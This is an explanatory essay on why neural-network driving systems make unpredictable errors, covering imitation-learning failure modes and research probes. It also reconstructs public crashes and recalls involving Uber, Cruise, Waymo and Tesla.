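The T² has a simple explanation. The network makes its first mistake at step t with probability ε(1−ε)^(t−1). In the worst case it never gets back on track, so the remaining T−t+1 steps all go wrong. Adding this up over every possible t gives

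Σ ε(1−ε)^(t−1) (T−t+1), which is about T²ε/2 when Tε is small.

Suppose a network makes ten decisions a second and gets one in 10,000 wrong. A 30-second drive contains 300 decisions. If each mistake spoiled only its own step, the average drive would have 0.03 bad steps. If the car could never recover from a mistake, every later step would be bad too. About 3 percent of drives would contain a mistake, and on average half the steps in those drives would be bad. The average across all drives would then be about 4.5 bad steps, 150 times as many. Doubling the drive to a minute would double the average in the first case but roughly quadruple it in the second, to about 18.

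According to *How To Guide Your Learner* (2023), the bound is tight, so imitation does this badly on some tasks. Driving isn't always one of them, because a car can often recover. In *LaWanle* (2026), Gao, Gao and colleagues tested where it can. They collected 269 junction turns from three simulators that reconstruct real streets, and ran six published driving networks and one of their own. In one simulator, four of the networks completed 87 to 91 percent of straight stretches but only 33 to 56 percent of turns. On a straight road, most networks steer a drifting car back into line.

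Tests of a network called garage show the mechanism directly. When the researchers placed it at positions from the human's drive, its plan for two seconds ahead fell outside a one-metre corridor around the human's path in 2 to 3 percent of frames inside a junction. This rose to 12 percent when garage continued from positions it had reached through its own driving. Small corrections were often enough to prevent a failure. The researchers took 71 turns that various networks had failed and rotated each planned path to cancel the car's heading error, typically by one or two degrees. With this change, 36 of the turns succeeded, compared with three when the rotations were the same size but in a random direction.

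The standard remedy is dataset aggregation, or DAgger, in which the network drives and an expert supplies the right action for the scenes it gets into. In theory this replaces T² in the bound with μT, where μ is the most bad steps that one mistake can add if the expert takes over straight afterwards. If a mistake adds at most one second of bad driving, or ten steps, the 30-second drive above has at most about 0.3 bad steps on average. But μ can be as large as the number of steps left in the drive, because even an expert may be unable to save a car that has moved into the path of a lorry.

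In practice, DAgger reduces failures but does not eliminate them. Gao and colleagues started from a lane-keeping network that passed 19 percent of the turns in one simulator. Training on human recordings raised this to 51 percent, and DAgger raised it to 76 percent. They then deliberately pushed the car off its line and trained the network to return. The network became good at recovering from these pushes but no better at the turns it drove unaided. In *RoG-DAgger*, Zhong, Sicking and colleagues (2026) worked on SimLingo, a widely used end-to-end research network. Collisions accounted for about 80 percent of its failed routes, and the researchers think these failures probably began as small imitation errors. Their version of DAgger raised SimLingo's success rate on unfamiliar scenes from 55 to 63 percent.

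### Effects mistaken for causes

A network can also copy human driving accurately by relying on the wrong cue. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A network whose camera images include the dashboard can predict braking almost perfectly from the light, so it learns to brake when the light is on. When the network drives by itself, the light comes on only after braking has started, so it can't prompt the network to brake. A network whose images leave out the dashboard has to learn to brake for things on the road, such as pedestrians, and so drives better even though it has less information.

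De Haan and colleagues used the brake light as an illustration and, as evidence, cited another group's results with networks that drove in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. The network that received the car's recent path predicted human driving better than one that did not. But when the networks drove in the game, the one without the recent path went nearly twice as far and had about half as many collisions, although the collision counts varied a lot between runs.

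*Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) describes two well-known versions of the problem that persist in current work. In the inertia problem, a network that receives the car's speed learns that a stopped car stays stopped. In the copycat problem, a network that receives past observations learns to repeat its last action. For example, a 30-second wait at a red light gives 300 frames at ten per second, and the driver pulls away in only one of them. A network that always predicted "stay stopped" would be right in 99.7 percent of those frames but would never move off. The paper calls such confusion "a standing hazard of imitation learning rather than a solved problem", because each instance has so far needed its own fix or an expensive expert on call.

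Withholding the misleading input can cause other errors. In *PlanT 2.0*, Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2025) tested a planning network in CARLA, a driving simulator, and left out the car's current speed because including it had made the driving worse. The network then behaved as though the speed limit indicated the car's speed. With a higher limit, it planned to stop closer to a pedestrian crossing the road, even if the car was already moving slowly.

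Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CADET*, measured how much a planner called SparseDrive depends on objects that shouldn't matter. They deleted detected objects from the planner's internal list one at a time and recorded how far the planned path moved. They also used geometry to judge whether each object could affect the car, for instance by being in its way or about to collide with it. On average, deleting an object that could affect the car moved the path 9.5 times as far as deleting one that couldn't. In individual frames, however, deleting the most influential irrelevant object moved the path as far as deleting a relevant one.

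The geometric test is rough. A careful driver may slow down beside a parked van in case a child runs out from behind it, so some of this "irrelevant" influence might be sensible caution. But even where the influence is a fault, the standard error scores would not show it, because suppressing the irrelevant objects changed those scores by less than 0.1 metres.

### Cues that stop working

Causal confusion is one of a wider family of errors called shortcuts, in which a network relies on a cue that worked in training instead of on what matters for the task. Suppose nearly every large patch of bright yellow beside the road in the training data is a sign. A network may learn to treat yellow as evidence of a sign, and then classify a road worker in a yellow jacket as a sign. The planner would then treat the worker as a fixed object and not account for the possibility that the worker steps into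 the road.

A shortcut is hard to notice because the driving looks right as long as the cue and the real thing occur together. Gerstenecker and colleagues separated the two in tests of PlanT 2.0, a network that had set a record for learned planners on a popular benchmark. It receives a list of objects rather than camera images, so they could move or delete one object at a time. The network usually steered round roadworks, but it also swerved when the researchers moved the roadworks into the opposite lane. When they deleted the traffic cones but left the large warning sign in the lane, it didn't react at all.

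The researchers found a stranger shortcut in overtaking, where the network had learned to plan as if the road was clear whenever the car was turned outwards. The training data came from a rule-based program that pulled out around an obstacle only when the oncoming lane was free, so a car that had already turned outwards always had a clear road. When the researchers rotated the car by hand while other traffic was approaching, the network's planned speed jumped to that of normal driving at about 10 to 15 degrees, whereas a human who had started to pull out and saw an oncoming car would brake.

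CARLA probably exaggerates the problem, because it has few kinds of obstacle and the program that supplied the demonstrations drove much more uniformly than people do. But networks can also learn shortcuts from recordings of real driving. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) points out that a network can get competitive driving scores using only the car's own motion and its navigation instructions. *CausalVAD* (2026) notes that planners relying on the car's past motion score very well in tests that only compare their plans with recorded driving.

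### Lessons from good driving only

The basic imitation loss measures only distance from the human's path, so it penalises a path one metre to the left exactly as much as a path one metre to the right, even if a lorry is coming on the left and the lane on the right is empty. Recordings of good driving contain the path that worked but no information about the paths beside it.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing End-to-End Autonomous Driving Safety via Negative-Aware Planning*, looked for dangerous paths close to the one the human drove. They took a library of about 16,000 paths, kept those that ran within a metre of the human's on average, and put them through an automatic safety check. In 85.8 percent of the training samples, at least one path between 0.3 and 1.0 metres from the human's scored zero. Some of these paths would not have ended in a crash in real traffic, where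 other vehicles can react, because the vehicles in the check only repeated their recorded movements. Even so, most scenes had a failing path that the imitation loss would rate as nearly correct.

The researchers then trained their network to avoid those paths, which ordinary training leaves out, as well as to follow the human one. The gains were modest. On difficult scenes the network scored 4.1 percent higher than the best comparable network, and on routine scenes it scored 93.3, compared with 92.9 for the best rival.

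Examples of good driving also don't show what to do once things have gone wrong. SimLingo's training data contain few moments just before a collision, but Zhong and colleagues found that such moments were frequent when the network drove by itself. PlanT 2.0 was trained on data without crashes, and after hitting something it often kept accelerating and hit something else.

Reinforcement learning addresses this weakness directly, so Waymo's system should be less exposed to it than one trained purely by imitation. But the penalties in reinforcement learning can only teach a network about dangers that the simulator produces.

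### Confident output on unfamiliar input

A network that classifies objects computes a score z_k for each category it knows, and usually converts the scores into probabilities with the formula

p_k = e^(z_k) / Σ e^(z_j).

The probabilities always add up to 1, and none of that total goes to "something else" unless engineers have added such a category. With two categories and scores of 2 and 0, the higher one gets 88 percent. If an unfamiliar object produces a stronger response that doubles both scores, to 4 and 0, the probability rises to 98 percent, although nothing has made that category more likely to be correct. A high probability means only that one known category scored well above the others, which can happen even when the training data contained nothing similar to the object.

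Planning networks have a related problem, because they normally output a path whether or not they have a good basis for one. In one scene used to test the network PlanT 2.0, a parked car pulls out and the network should slow down. It did so at the distances that were usual in training. When the researchers moved the self-driving car to within six metres of the parked one, which never occurred in the training data, the network planned to drive on at 36 km/h, and the plan looked no different from any other. This is only indirect evidence of overconfidence, since PlanT 2.0 does not assign probabilities to its paths.

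Missy Cummings argues in IEEE Spectrum that learned driving models cannot assess whether their estimates are good enough. One of her examples is a Cruise robotaxi that hit a bus in 2023 after its model used a prediction of where the bus ended instead of a correct lidar reading. Her claim is too broad for neural networks in general, because engineers can train a network to estimate its uncertainty, though those estimates may not be reliable on unfamiliar input.

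### Looking inside the network

In most of the experiments so far, researchers change a scene and watch how the system drives. Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, also examined the numbers that driving networks compute internally, to find out whether better driving comes from better prediction of other vehicles or from rules of thumb that usually work.

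The study compared three policies (networks that choose or predict driving actions). One was trained by imitation on up to 80,000 recorded Waymo scenes, and another by reinforcement learning on up to 10,000. The third, SMART, is a published model that predicts the movements of many vehicles at once. The scenes had no traffic lights or overpasses because the simulator for the first two policies could not handle them.

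The researchers mainly used a linear probe, a very simple classifier that they trained on a policy's internal numbers. The probe predicted which square of an 8 × 8 grid a nearby vehicle would occupy one, two, three or four seconds later. They trained another probe on the policy's raw input. If the first probe is more accurate, the policy has probably computed something about where the vehicle is going.

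With more data, the imitation policy's rate of collisions with other vehicles fell from 18.3 to 7.3 percent, and the reinforcement-learning policy's fell from 9.1 to 2.3 percent. The probes also showed that both policies got better at disregarding distant vehicles but still gave weight to nearby vehicles that were moving away, as well as to those coming closer.

The researchers then looked at episodes that ended in a collision. If a policy had anticipated the danger, the probe's signal should have risen around the other vehicle several seconds before impact. For the imitation policy, the signal was weak and spread out at four, three and two seconds before impact and became concentrated near the car only in the last second. At 30 miles per hour, a car covers about 13 metres in a second, roughly the distance it needs to brake to a stop on a dry road. The reinforcement-learning policy showed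 a similar pattern, but it crashed so rarely that many squares of its grid had too little data. The researchers report maps of signal strength but not the percentage of collisions recognized late, and they didn't apply this test to SMART.

The result describes how these policies crash, but not how often they notice danger late. When a policy recognizes a threat early and avoids it, no collision happens and the analysis excludes the episode. Some late recognition is therefore to be expected in a set made up only of crashes. A simple probe can also miss information that the network stores in a more complicated form.

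Two further tests don't depend on selecting crashes. In one, the researchers removed all other vehicles from 10,000 scenes, and the policies left the road more often, even though driving should have been easier. The policies had apparently been using surrounding traffic to tell where the road went, since the training data contained few empty roads. The effect shrank as the training data grew.

In the other test, the researchers altered a policy's internal prediction of one nearby vehicle and checked whether its plan changed. The plan changed in 36 of 59 cases for the imitation policy, 37 of 58 for the reinforcement-learning policy and 40 of 64 for SMART. In 34 of these cases the researchers replaced a wrong prediction with the right one, which improved the plan in 20. Bad predictions therefore cause some bad plans, and a policy that predicts better should drive better. The imitation and reinforcement-learning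 policies had only 1.2 to 1.4 million weights and did not process camera images, so commercial systems may do considerably better.

### Why nobody can list the errors in advance

Cummings wrote in 2023 that "the myriad failure modes are extremely hard to predict", because nobody can model every possibility. *Dual-Process System* (Czarnecki, 2024) lists "unpredictable outputs for rare inputs" among the drawbacks of fast, intuition-like driving networks. Some parts of the argument behind these claims are stronger than others.

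Errors in learned driving systems are hard to foresee partly because there is no written rule to inspect. An engineer who reads a line of code that stops the car for cones can see at once that it ignores warning signs, but nobody can see this by reading millions of weights. Hand-written software also surprises its authors, as Cummings herself stresses. Learned systems can still be inspected in other ways. Gerstenecker and colleagues discovered the dependence on cones by deleting the cones, and Guo and colleagues' audit accurately identified irrelevant influences in an artificial test where the right answers were known. But each of these methods requires someone to choose what to delete, move or measure, and nobody would think to test whether a car's own angle leads it to treat the road as clear without some reason to suspect it.

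Errors are also hard to foresee because familiar features can combine in too many ways for anyone to list every situation. Engineers may not need a complete list, however, because failures cluster. Gao and colleagues' networks failed mainly at turns, and in about nine of ten failed turns the car hit no other vehicle. An engineer can therefore predict that the next failure will probably involve a junction, and can test junctions more thoroughly.

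This reply is largely right, but people usually discover the clusters after the failures. Gao and colleagues say the turns surprised them, since the same kinds of network had scored close to human drivers on a leading benchmark. Cummings says nobody had anticipated phantom braking, in which a car brakes hard for no obvious reason. By May 2022, NHTSA had received 758 complaints about it from Tesla owners. Phantom braking is now a familiar category of failure, so engineers can expect more of it, but they do not know where it will happen.

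Failures also cluster differently from one network to the next. In one simulator, two networks failed mostly by not taking the turn, one by stalling, and the other four by leaving the road. The network that did best there passed 68 percent of the turns, but it passed only 9 percent in another simulator.

A third difficulty is underspecification. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified if it can produce many different networks that do equally well on test data resembling the training data. Suppose every stop sign in a dataset is both red and octagonal. A network that relies on colour and one that relies on shape will get the same test score, and training produces one or the other more or less arbitrarily. Nobody can tell which it has produced until the network meets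 a sun-bleached sign.

D'Amour and colleagues showed that this happens in practice. They trained networks that were identical except for the random seed, which sets things like the starting weights. The networks scored about the same on ordinary tests but differed on stress tests. The examples included image recognition, medical imaging and language, but not driving. The closest evidence from driving comes from comparisons of networks with different designs. In *LaWanle*, two networks both scored 0.46 overall in one simulator, but one passed 51 percent of the turns and the other 68 percent. *Benchmarking Autonomous Driving Planners Across Leaderboards* (2025) reports that two networks scored 51 and 56 on one set of routes, but 56 and 100 in a scenario where the car loses control.

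Underspecification makes it hard to predict a network's behaviour from its training method and its score. It matters less when testing the finished network, because the weights that go into the cars are fixed. Testers can find out which cue that network uses by showing it a bleached stop sign, but only if they think of that test. The result may not hold for the next version, because retraining can produce a network that uses a different cue.

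Finally, a small change in the scene can change the outcome. Gao and colleagues ran the turns in one simulator from eight slightly different starts. These varied by up to half a metre to the side, three degrees in heading or one metre per second in speed, or began 15 metres further back. For most networks, 23 to 41 percent of the turns succeeded from some starts and failed from others. Ten metres before the junction, most of the failing drives were still hard to tell from the successful ones. When the researchers rotated the car by four degrees at the entrance to turns that three networks had completed successfully, between a fifth and a third of those turns failed.

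Yet this sensitivity has a pattern. Shifting the car sideways by five centimetres caused one failure in 176 runs. The four-degree rotation did harm in only one direction for each network, towards the inside of the turn for two of them and towards the outside for the third. Someone who knew this could predict which small errors would be dangerous for a given network, but not which drives would contain them. The effects of other changes are harder to work out. Cummings suggests that the angle of the sun may be why a self-driving car can behave differently on the same road at different times of day.

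### Rates, and the comparison with people

Engineers can still forecast how often a system will fail. In Jeon and colleagues' experiments, collision rates followed a fairly smooth curve as the training data grew, and failures did the same in Waymo's larger study. Similarly, insurers can estimate how many claims a city's human drivers will produce next year without knowing who will crash.

Such forecasts hold only while conditions stay similar. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) tested planners on a random set of traffic scenes and on a set with more interaction between vehicles, and the planners ranked differently on the two sets. SMART's collision rate also rose markedly when the surrounding traffic drove cautiously, perhaps because SMART wrongly predicted how readily other drivers would yield. A collision rate measured in one city may therefore be a poor guide to the rate in another.

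Individual human lapses can't be predicted either. Nobody can say which driver will look down at a phone this evening, or at which junction. Unpredictable individual errors are therefore not unique to neural networks, and their unpredictability does not by itself show that neural networks are less safe than people.

Human driving errors are easier to foresee than those of learned systems. People have felt tiredness, drink, distraction and haste themselves, so they can imagine most of what these do to a driver. A pedestrian who sees a driver looking at a phone knows to wait. People have no similar experience that would lead them to expect a car to leave the road because the other traffic had disappeared, or to accelerate after a crash. A new version of the software can also introduce new kinds of error, while the ways people drive badly change slowly.

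### What "unpredictable" means

The evidence supports calling a learned driving system's individual errors "unpredictable". Even engineers who have a trained network's weights, training data and all its test results can't reliably say in which untested scene it will next make a serious mistake, or what it will do there. That remains true until someone runs the network on that scene, or on one similar enough to produce the same mistake. This limit doesn't apply to the overall error rate under familiar conditions, or to kinds of failure that testers have already found.

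It also doesn't mean that the errors are random. Unless its designers have built in an element of chance, a network given the same input produces the same output, and when Gao and colleagues repeated a simulated drive without changing anything, they got exactly the same result. Anyone could see next month's bad plan by running the network on the sensor readings from that failure, but nobody has those readings in advance.

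## What failures on the road have looked like

After a self-driving car fails on the road, its logs contain sensor readings that nobody had beforehand. Investigators can replay them to find out whether the sensors missed something, the software misjudged what they detected, or the car responded badly to a correct judgment.

Few of these reconstructions are public. As of April 2026, NTSB's *Automated Driving Systems Investigations* listed only two completed investigations of crashes involving an automated driving system, including one of a low-speed shuttle in Las Vegas, and two open investigations. For most other failures, the best public source is a software recall, a formal notice to NHTSA of a safety defect that the company remedies by changing the software or operating limits. The company writes the notice itself, often in a few paragraphs.

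### A wrong label

On the night of March 18, 2018, a Volvo SUV that Uber was using to test its automated driving system hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board used the car's data to reconstruct the last few seconds before the crash.

Uber's software gave each object a label, such as vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other". The label usually came with a goal. For example, the software assumed that a vehicle in a traffic lane would continue along it. To predict an object's path, the software combined this goal with the places where the sensors had already detected the object. When the label changed, the software stopped using those earlier locations. An object labelled "other" had no goal, so the software treated it as stationary.

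| Seconds before impact | Label for Herzberg | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
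| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane and fully in its path |

The sensors tracked Herzberg until the impact, and her successive positions formed a line across the road. But the software lost that history each time it changed her label. The goals it assumed for each label also contributed to the failure. It labeled her a bicycle for about a second, long enough to build up some history, but still predicted that she would travel along the lane.

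Uber's system could predict that someone would cross away from a crosswalk only if it had consistently labelled them a pedestrian, and it never gave Herzberg that label. The NTSB explained that the design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". The road was familiar, since Uber's fleet had driven this 11-mile loop about 50,000 times.

A correct prediction 2.5 seconds before impact would probably have been early enough for the car to stop. The car was then about 48 metres away. Uber limited how hard the car could brake, to 7 metres per second squared, and how quickly the braking could build up. Within those limits, a car at 44.6 mph needs about 42 metres to stop.

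By 1.2 seconds before impact, the car could no longer stop in time within its braking limits. The software then held off braking for one second while it checked that the hazard was real. Uber had added this delay because it feared that false alarms would cause violent, unnecessary manoeuvres. The design also didn't allow hard braking just to soften a collision, so after the delay the software sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

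Two other safeguards were missing. One was Volvo's own emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, partly because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements. Its braking system avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three, though the simulation assumed perfect sensors. The other safeguard was the human operator, who was streaming a television show on a phone. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. It also criticized Uber for cutting the number of operators in each car from two to one and rarely checking whether they were watching the road.

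Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes. According to Fortune (2019), Uber told the NTSB that the new version would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact. This is Uber's own estimate for a scene it already knew about.

### A prediction that outweighed the sensors

In Tempe, the software discarded useful information about the past. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023), from General Motors' robotaxi company Cruise, explains how, on March 23, 2023, a Cruise driverless car in San Francisco relied too much on an earlier observation.

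An articulated bus, which has two sections joined by a hinge, pulled out of a stop ahead of a Cruise self-driving car. The software detected both sections, but then the rear section blocked the car's view of the front one. The software predicted that the front would keep moving forward in traffic and that the rear would follow, but the bus was slowing down. The car braked too late and hit the bus at 10 mph, according to The Drive's *Cruise Recalls All of Its Autonomous Cars After Bus Crash* (2023). CBS News (2023) reported Cruise's statement that nobody was hurt.

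Cruise's notice differs from Cummings's account in IEEE Spectrum, in which the model rejected correct lidar data and relied on the dimensions of a normal bus. The notice mentions neither the dimensions nor any rejected data. But the rear section of the bus must have been in view, since it was blocking the front. In both accounts, the software relied on an assumption about the bus even though the sensors provided better evidence.

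Keeping track of hidden objects is normally a good idea. A car that tracked only what its sensors could currently detect might pull out in front of a cyclist who had just passed behind a van. But it is hard to decide how much weight to give a guess about the hidden part of an object relative to a measurement of the visible part.

Cruise traced the fault to a software release ten weeks before the crash, and installed a correction on all affected cars within two days. Such a quick correction could mean that the fault was in ordinary code, although engineers can also retrain a small network quickly. Cruise listed the cause on the recall form as "NR", for "not reported".

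### A stop in the middle of a turn

Another driverless Cruise car crashed on June 3, 2022, while turning left across oncoming traffic. A Toyota Prius was approaching at about 40 mph in a lane for buses and right turns, where the limit was 25. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2022), the software predicted that the Prius would turn right, into the Cruise car's path. A safety feature called the "reflexive planner" then braked hard to avoid a front-end collision. The Prius instead went straight and hit the Cruise car near its right rear wheel, injuring passengers in both cars.

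Cruise defended the decision to brake as the less dangerous of two options, and the police put most of the blame on the Prius driver. Cummings calls it the worst possible decision, because the Prius was going too fast to turn. A rough calculation supports her point about the speed. The sideways acceleration in a turn is the speed squared divided by the radius of the turn. At 40 mph on a street corner with a radius of 15 metres, that is about 21 metres per second squared, more than twice what ordinary tyres allow on a dry road. The Prius driver would have had to slow to about 25 mph to turn. Whether that was still possible depends on how far away the Prius was, and Cruise's notice doesn't give the distance.

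Cruise argued that it was reasonable to expect the Prius to turn right because of its lane. Drivers in a right-turn lane usually do turn right, but the Prius's speed suggested that it would not. Cruise's cars had made more than 123,560 driverless turns of this kind with only one such incident. Cruise stopped its cars from making these turns until it had updated the software, and concluded that the new version would have chosen a path that avoided the crash.

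### Water on a fast road

A car can also recognize a danger but not respond strongly enough. On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded road with a 40 mph limit. It detected water that might be too deep to drive through, slowed down and kept going, according to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026) warns that driving onto a flooded road can cause a loss of control.

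A car should slow down for a puddle but stop or take another route for deep water, and the two can look much the same from the surface. Waymo left the cause blank on the form, so any explanation is a guess. Imitation learning could produce this error, because recorded drivers who go through water mostly slow down and make it through. The cause could equally be a threshold that an engineer set by hand. Waymo says the defect affects "higher speed roadways", where stopping in a lane risks a rear-end collision, so the software may have been designed to avoid stopping there.

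The recall covered 3,791 driving systems. On the day of the incident, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from fast roads that were likely to flood. In May, NHTSA recorded that the final remedy was still under development. These interim measures made the cars less likely to encounter deep water but didn't make them better at assessing it.

### A police officer out of view

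On November 19, 2026, Waymo filed a recall because its cars might not obey police officers directing traffic by hand. The recall covered 4,488 vehicles, apparently the whole driverless fleet, as Rivers reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026). The cars recognized the signal to stop, but they might not stay stopped and might enter the junction without permission, according to Jiemian News' *Waymo在美召回4488辆自动驾驶汽车，因车辆可能无法遵守交警手势停车* (2026).

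The recall followed a collision. A Waymo car had obeyed an officer's directions, but then something temporarily blocked its view of the officer, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Most likely, the car stopped following the instruction when it could no longer see the officer. A human driver knows that an order to stop holds until the officer changes it, even if a lorry passes between them. In December 2025, Waymo issued a recall for a similar error, in which cars stopped for a school bus and then set off too soon.

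Claims Journal reports that Waymo completed the update on November 6, while Jiemian News reports that the recall covers software older than a September 17 update. Both dates could be right if the update took seven weeks to reach every car.

### Braking for nothing

In phantom braking, a car seems to respond to a danger that isn't there. Besides the 758 complaints to NHTSA from Tesla owners, Cummings cites a 2023 report in the German newspaper *Handelsblatt* of 1,500 complaints about braking problems in Teslas. These counts don't show how often phantom braking happens, because owners choose whether to complain, the *Handelsblatt* figure may include other brake faults, and neither count comes with the number of miles driven.

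Cummings wrote in 2023 that the cause of phantom braking was still a mystery and that cars from many manufacturers had the problem. She mentions a shadow on the road as one possible trigger. She also estimates that self-driving cars have about twice as many rear-end collisions as human drivers. Rear-end collisions were also common among Uber's test cars. In 25 of the 37 crashes and incidents they had in autonomous mode before the fatal 2018 crash in Tempe, another vehicle hit the test car from behind. These figures don't measure phantom braking, because a car that brakes correctly for a pedestrian can also be hit by a driver following too closely.

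Some false alarms may be the price of caution. Suppose the software estimates a probability p that there is something solid ahead. Braking for nothing has a cost F, and failing to brake for a real obstacle has a cost M. Braking is the better choice when

pM > (1 − p)F, which means p > F/(F + M).

If hitting an obstacle is 99 times as bad as stopping needlessly, the car should brake whenever the probability that an obstacle is really there exceeds 1 percent. Close to that threshold, about 99 of every 100 stops will be unnecessary, even if the software's estimates are perfect. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but makes the car more likely to hit a real obstacle. Uber accepted a similar risk when it added its one-second delay.

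Two recent fatal crashes may have involved phantom braking, but nobody has shown that they did. A car can also stop because its driver brakes or a part fails. In both crashes, a Tesla was stationary in a live traffic lane with driver assistance on, according to Popa (2026), in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla driver who died when his car stopped on highway*, reports that Florida troopers couldn't explain why one of the cars had stopped. Tesla redacted the reasons from its federal reports.

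### The investigations of Tesla

With Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, a crash usually means that both the software and the supervising driver failed. Crash counts leave out every error that a driver corrected in time.

NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of FSD in poor visibility in October 2024, after four crashes. In March 2026, the agency upgraded it to an engineering analysis, the stage that typically comes before a recall, and extended it to an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*. By then, NHTSA had linked nine crashes to the problem, one of them fatal. It was also checking six more, as FOX 13 Seattle's *NHTSA heightens investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system* reports.

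Sun glare, fog and dust can blind Tesla's cameras. The software is supposed to detect this and warn the driver. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, it failed to detect the poor visibility or gave no warning until just before impact, according to the agency's March 2026 filing. Tesla began working on an update in 2024, but the update might have prevented only three of the nine crashes, according to CBT News' *NHTSA escalates Tesla FSD investigation after additional crashes*. NHTSA didn't know which cars had received the update, and suspected Tesla was under-reporting such crashes.

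In October 2025, NHTSA opened a separate investigation into possible traffic violations by Teslas using FSD. It covers 2.88 million vehicles and began with 58 reports, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people, according to Xinhua's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026). In six of the crashes, a Tesla using FSD entered a junction on a red light and hit another vehicle. Other reports describe cars changing lanes into oncoming traffic. The agency is also examining how FSD behaves at rail crossings, after US senators raised concerns about near-collisions there, but Xinhua gives no separate count of those incidents.

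Neither investigation appears to have led to a recall by early December 2026. The traffic-law counts also don't show which step failed. Some owners complained that FSD misread traffic lights and others that it didn't stop fully at red, which may be different faults. Details of individual crashes may be slow to emerge. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reports further deaths found in federal records, but redactions again limit what the public can learn. Autopilot is Tesla's older driver assistance system. A record that either system was on doesn't show that it caused the crash.

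In October 2026, NHTSA separately began reviewing a petition alleging that Tesla's driverless robotaxis speed in active school zones (NHTSA, *ODI Resume*, 2026). The agency lists four incidents and no crashes, and has not yet decided whether to grant the petition and investigate.

### Detected but misjudged

In the Uber, Cruise and Waymo cases, the sensors had detected the person, vehicle or water involved. The systems then made errors in labelling it, predicting its movement, assessing its danger or retaining an instruction. This fits the idea that judgment is harder than seeing in driving.

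Five cases are weak evidence for a general rule. Even if they were a random sample of failures, the true share of "detected but misjudged" errors could be as low as 55 percent, because at that share all five cases would be of this kind about 1 time in 20 (0.55^5 ≈ 0.05). They aren't a random sample, because they became public through a crash or a recall. The companies also wrote most of the accounts. All five cars had lidar and radar as well as cameras, which made them less likely to miss an object completely.

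The Tesla visibility investigation is an exception to the pattern of systems detecting an object and then misjudging it. According to Carscoops, FSD may fail to detect other vehicles at all when visibility is poor. Phantom braking is another exception, because there may be nothing to detect. The public cases therefore support only the narrower conclusion that a car with good sensors can still make serious errors of judgment.

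These cases provide even less evidence that learning caused the errors. In Tempe, the changing labels may have come from a learned classifier, but people designed the software to drop an object's history, to assign no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, and to include the one-second delay. Uber's procedures also left one distracted operator as the last safeguard. The Cruise left-turn crash is a better candidate for a learned error, because it began with a wrong prediction and Cruise's remedy included better predictions. But Cruise didn't disclose whether that prediction came from a neural network, or how its reflexive planner worked. For the bus and the flood, the companies didn't give a cause. Outsiders can often tell which step failed, but not whether the fault was in a network's weights or in hand-written code.

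## Why a repaired failure can come back

A company that learns its driverless cars mishandle a situation can send new software to the whole fleet within weeks. Waymo did this for school buses and again for freeway work zones, and both times its cars later made what looked like the same mistake. Waymo's recall notices to NHTSA are more detailed than most, so outsiders can follow what went wrong, what the company changed and what happened next.

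### School buses

On September 22, 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta came out of a side street towards the right side of a school bus that had its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. The car stopped, then drove round the front of the bus, near students who were getting off, and continued past the stop arm on the other side. NHTSA opened an investigation in October with the notice *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week by then, and the agency thought it very likely that similar incidents had already happened.

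In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traced the behaviour to a software release of August 20, which reached most of its fleet in mid-September. The cars already had features to keep them from holding up "priority vehicles", including public buses and school buses. These features caused no known trouble at school buses until the August release changed how the system predicts other road users' intentions. After that change, the system sometimes classified a car that was stopped or stopping for a school bus as blocking that bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on to clear the path.

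In October, Waymo's engineers investigated a rise in the number of its cars passing stopped school buses. They found that the software prioritized getting out of another vehicle's way over staying stopped for a school bus. On October 30, an internal committee decided not to wait for the next scheduled release to fix this. Waymo sent its cars new software without that priority in stages between November 5 and November 17. It filed the recall on December 10, after the repair was complete. The recall covered 3,067 driving systems, and Waymo knew of 12 related citations and no collisions.

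According to Quartz's *Waymo has a school bus problem*, Waymo said in a letter of November 5 that updates were in place "to resolve the issue". The school district in Austin, Texas, kept recording violations, and on November 20 its lawyers complained that five had occurred after the letter. Those five are weak evidence against the fix, since some cars didn't receive it until November 17. The district had documented 19 violations by November 20, and The Truth About Cars' *Waymo Issues Recall Over Software Allowing For Illegal Maneuvers* quotes a district official who counted a 20th citation as of December 1. That later citation is stronger evidence. By the middle of January the total was 24, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*.

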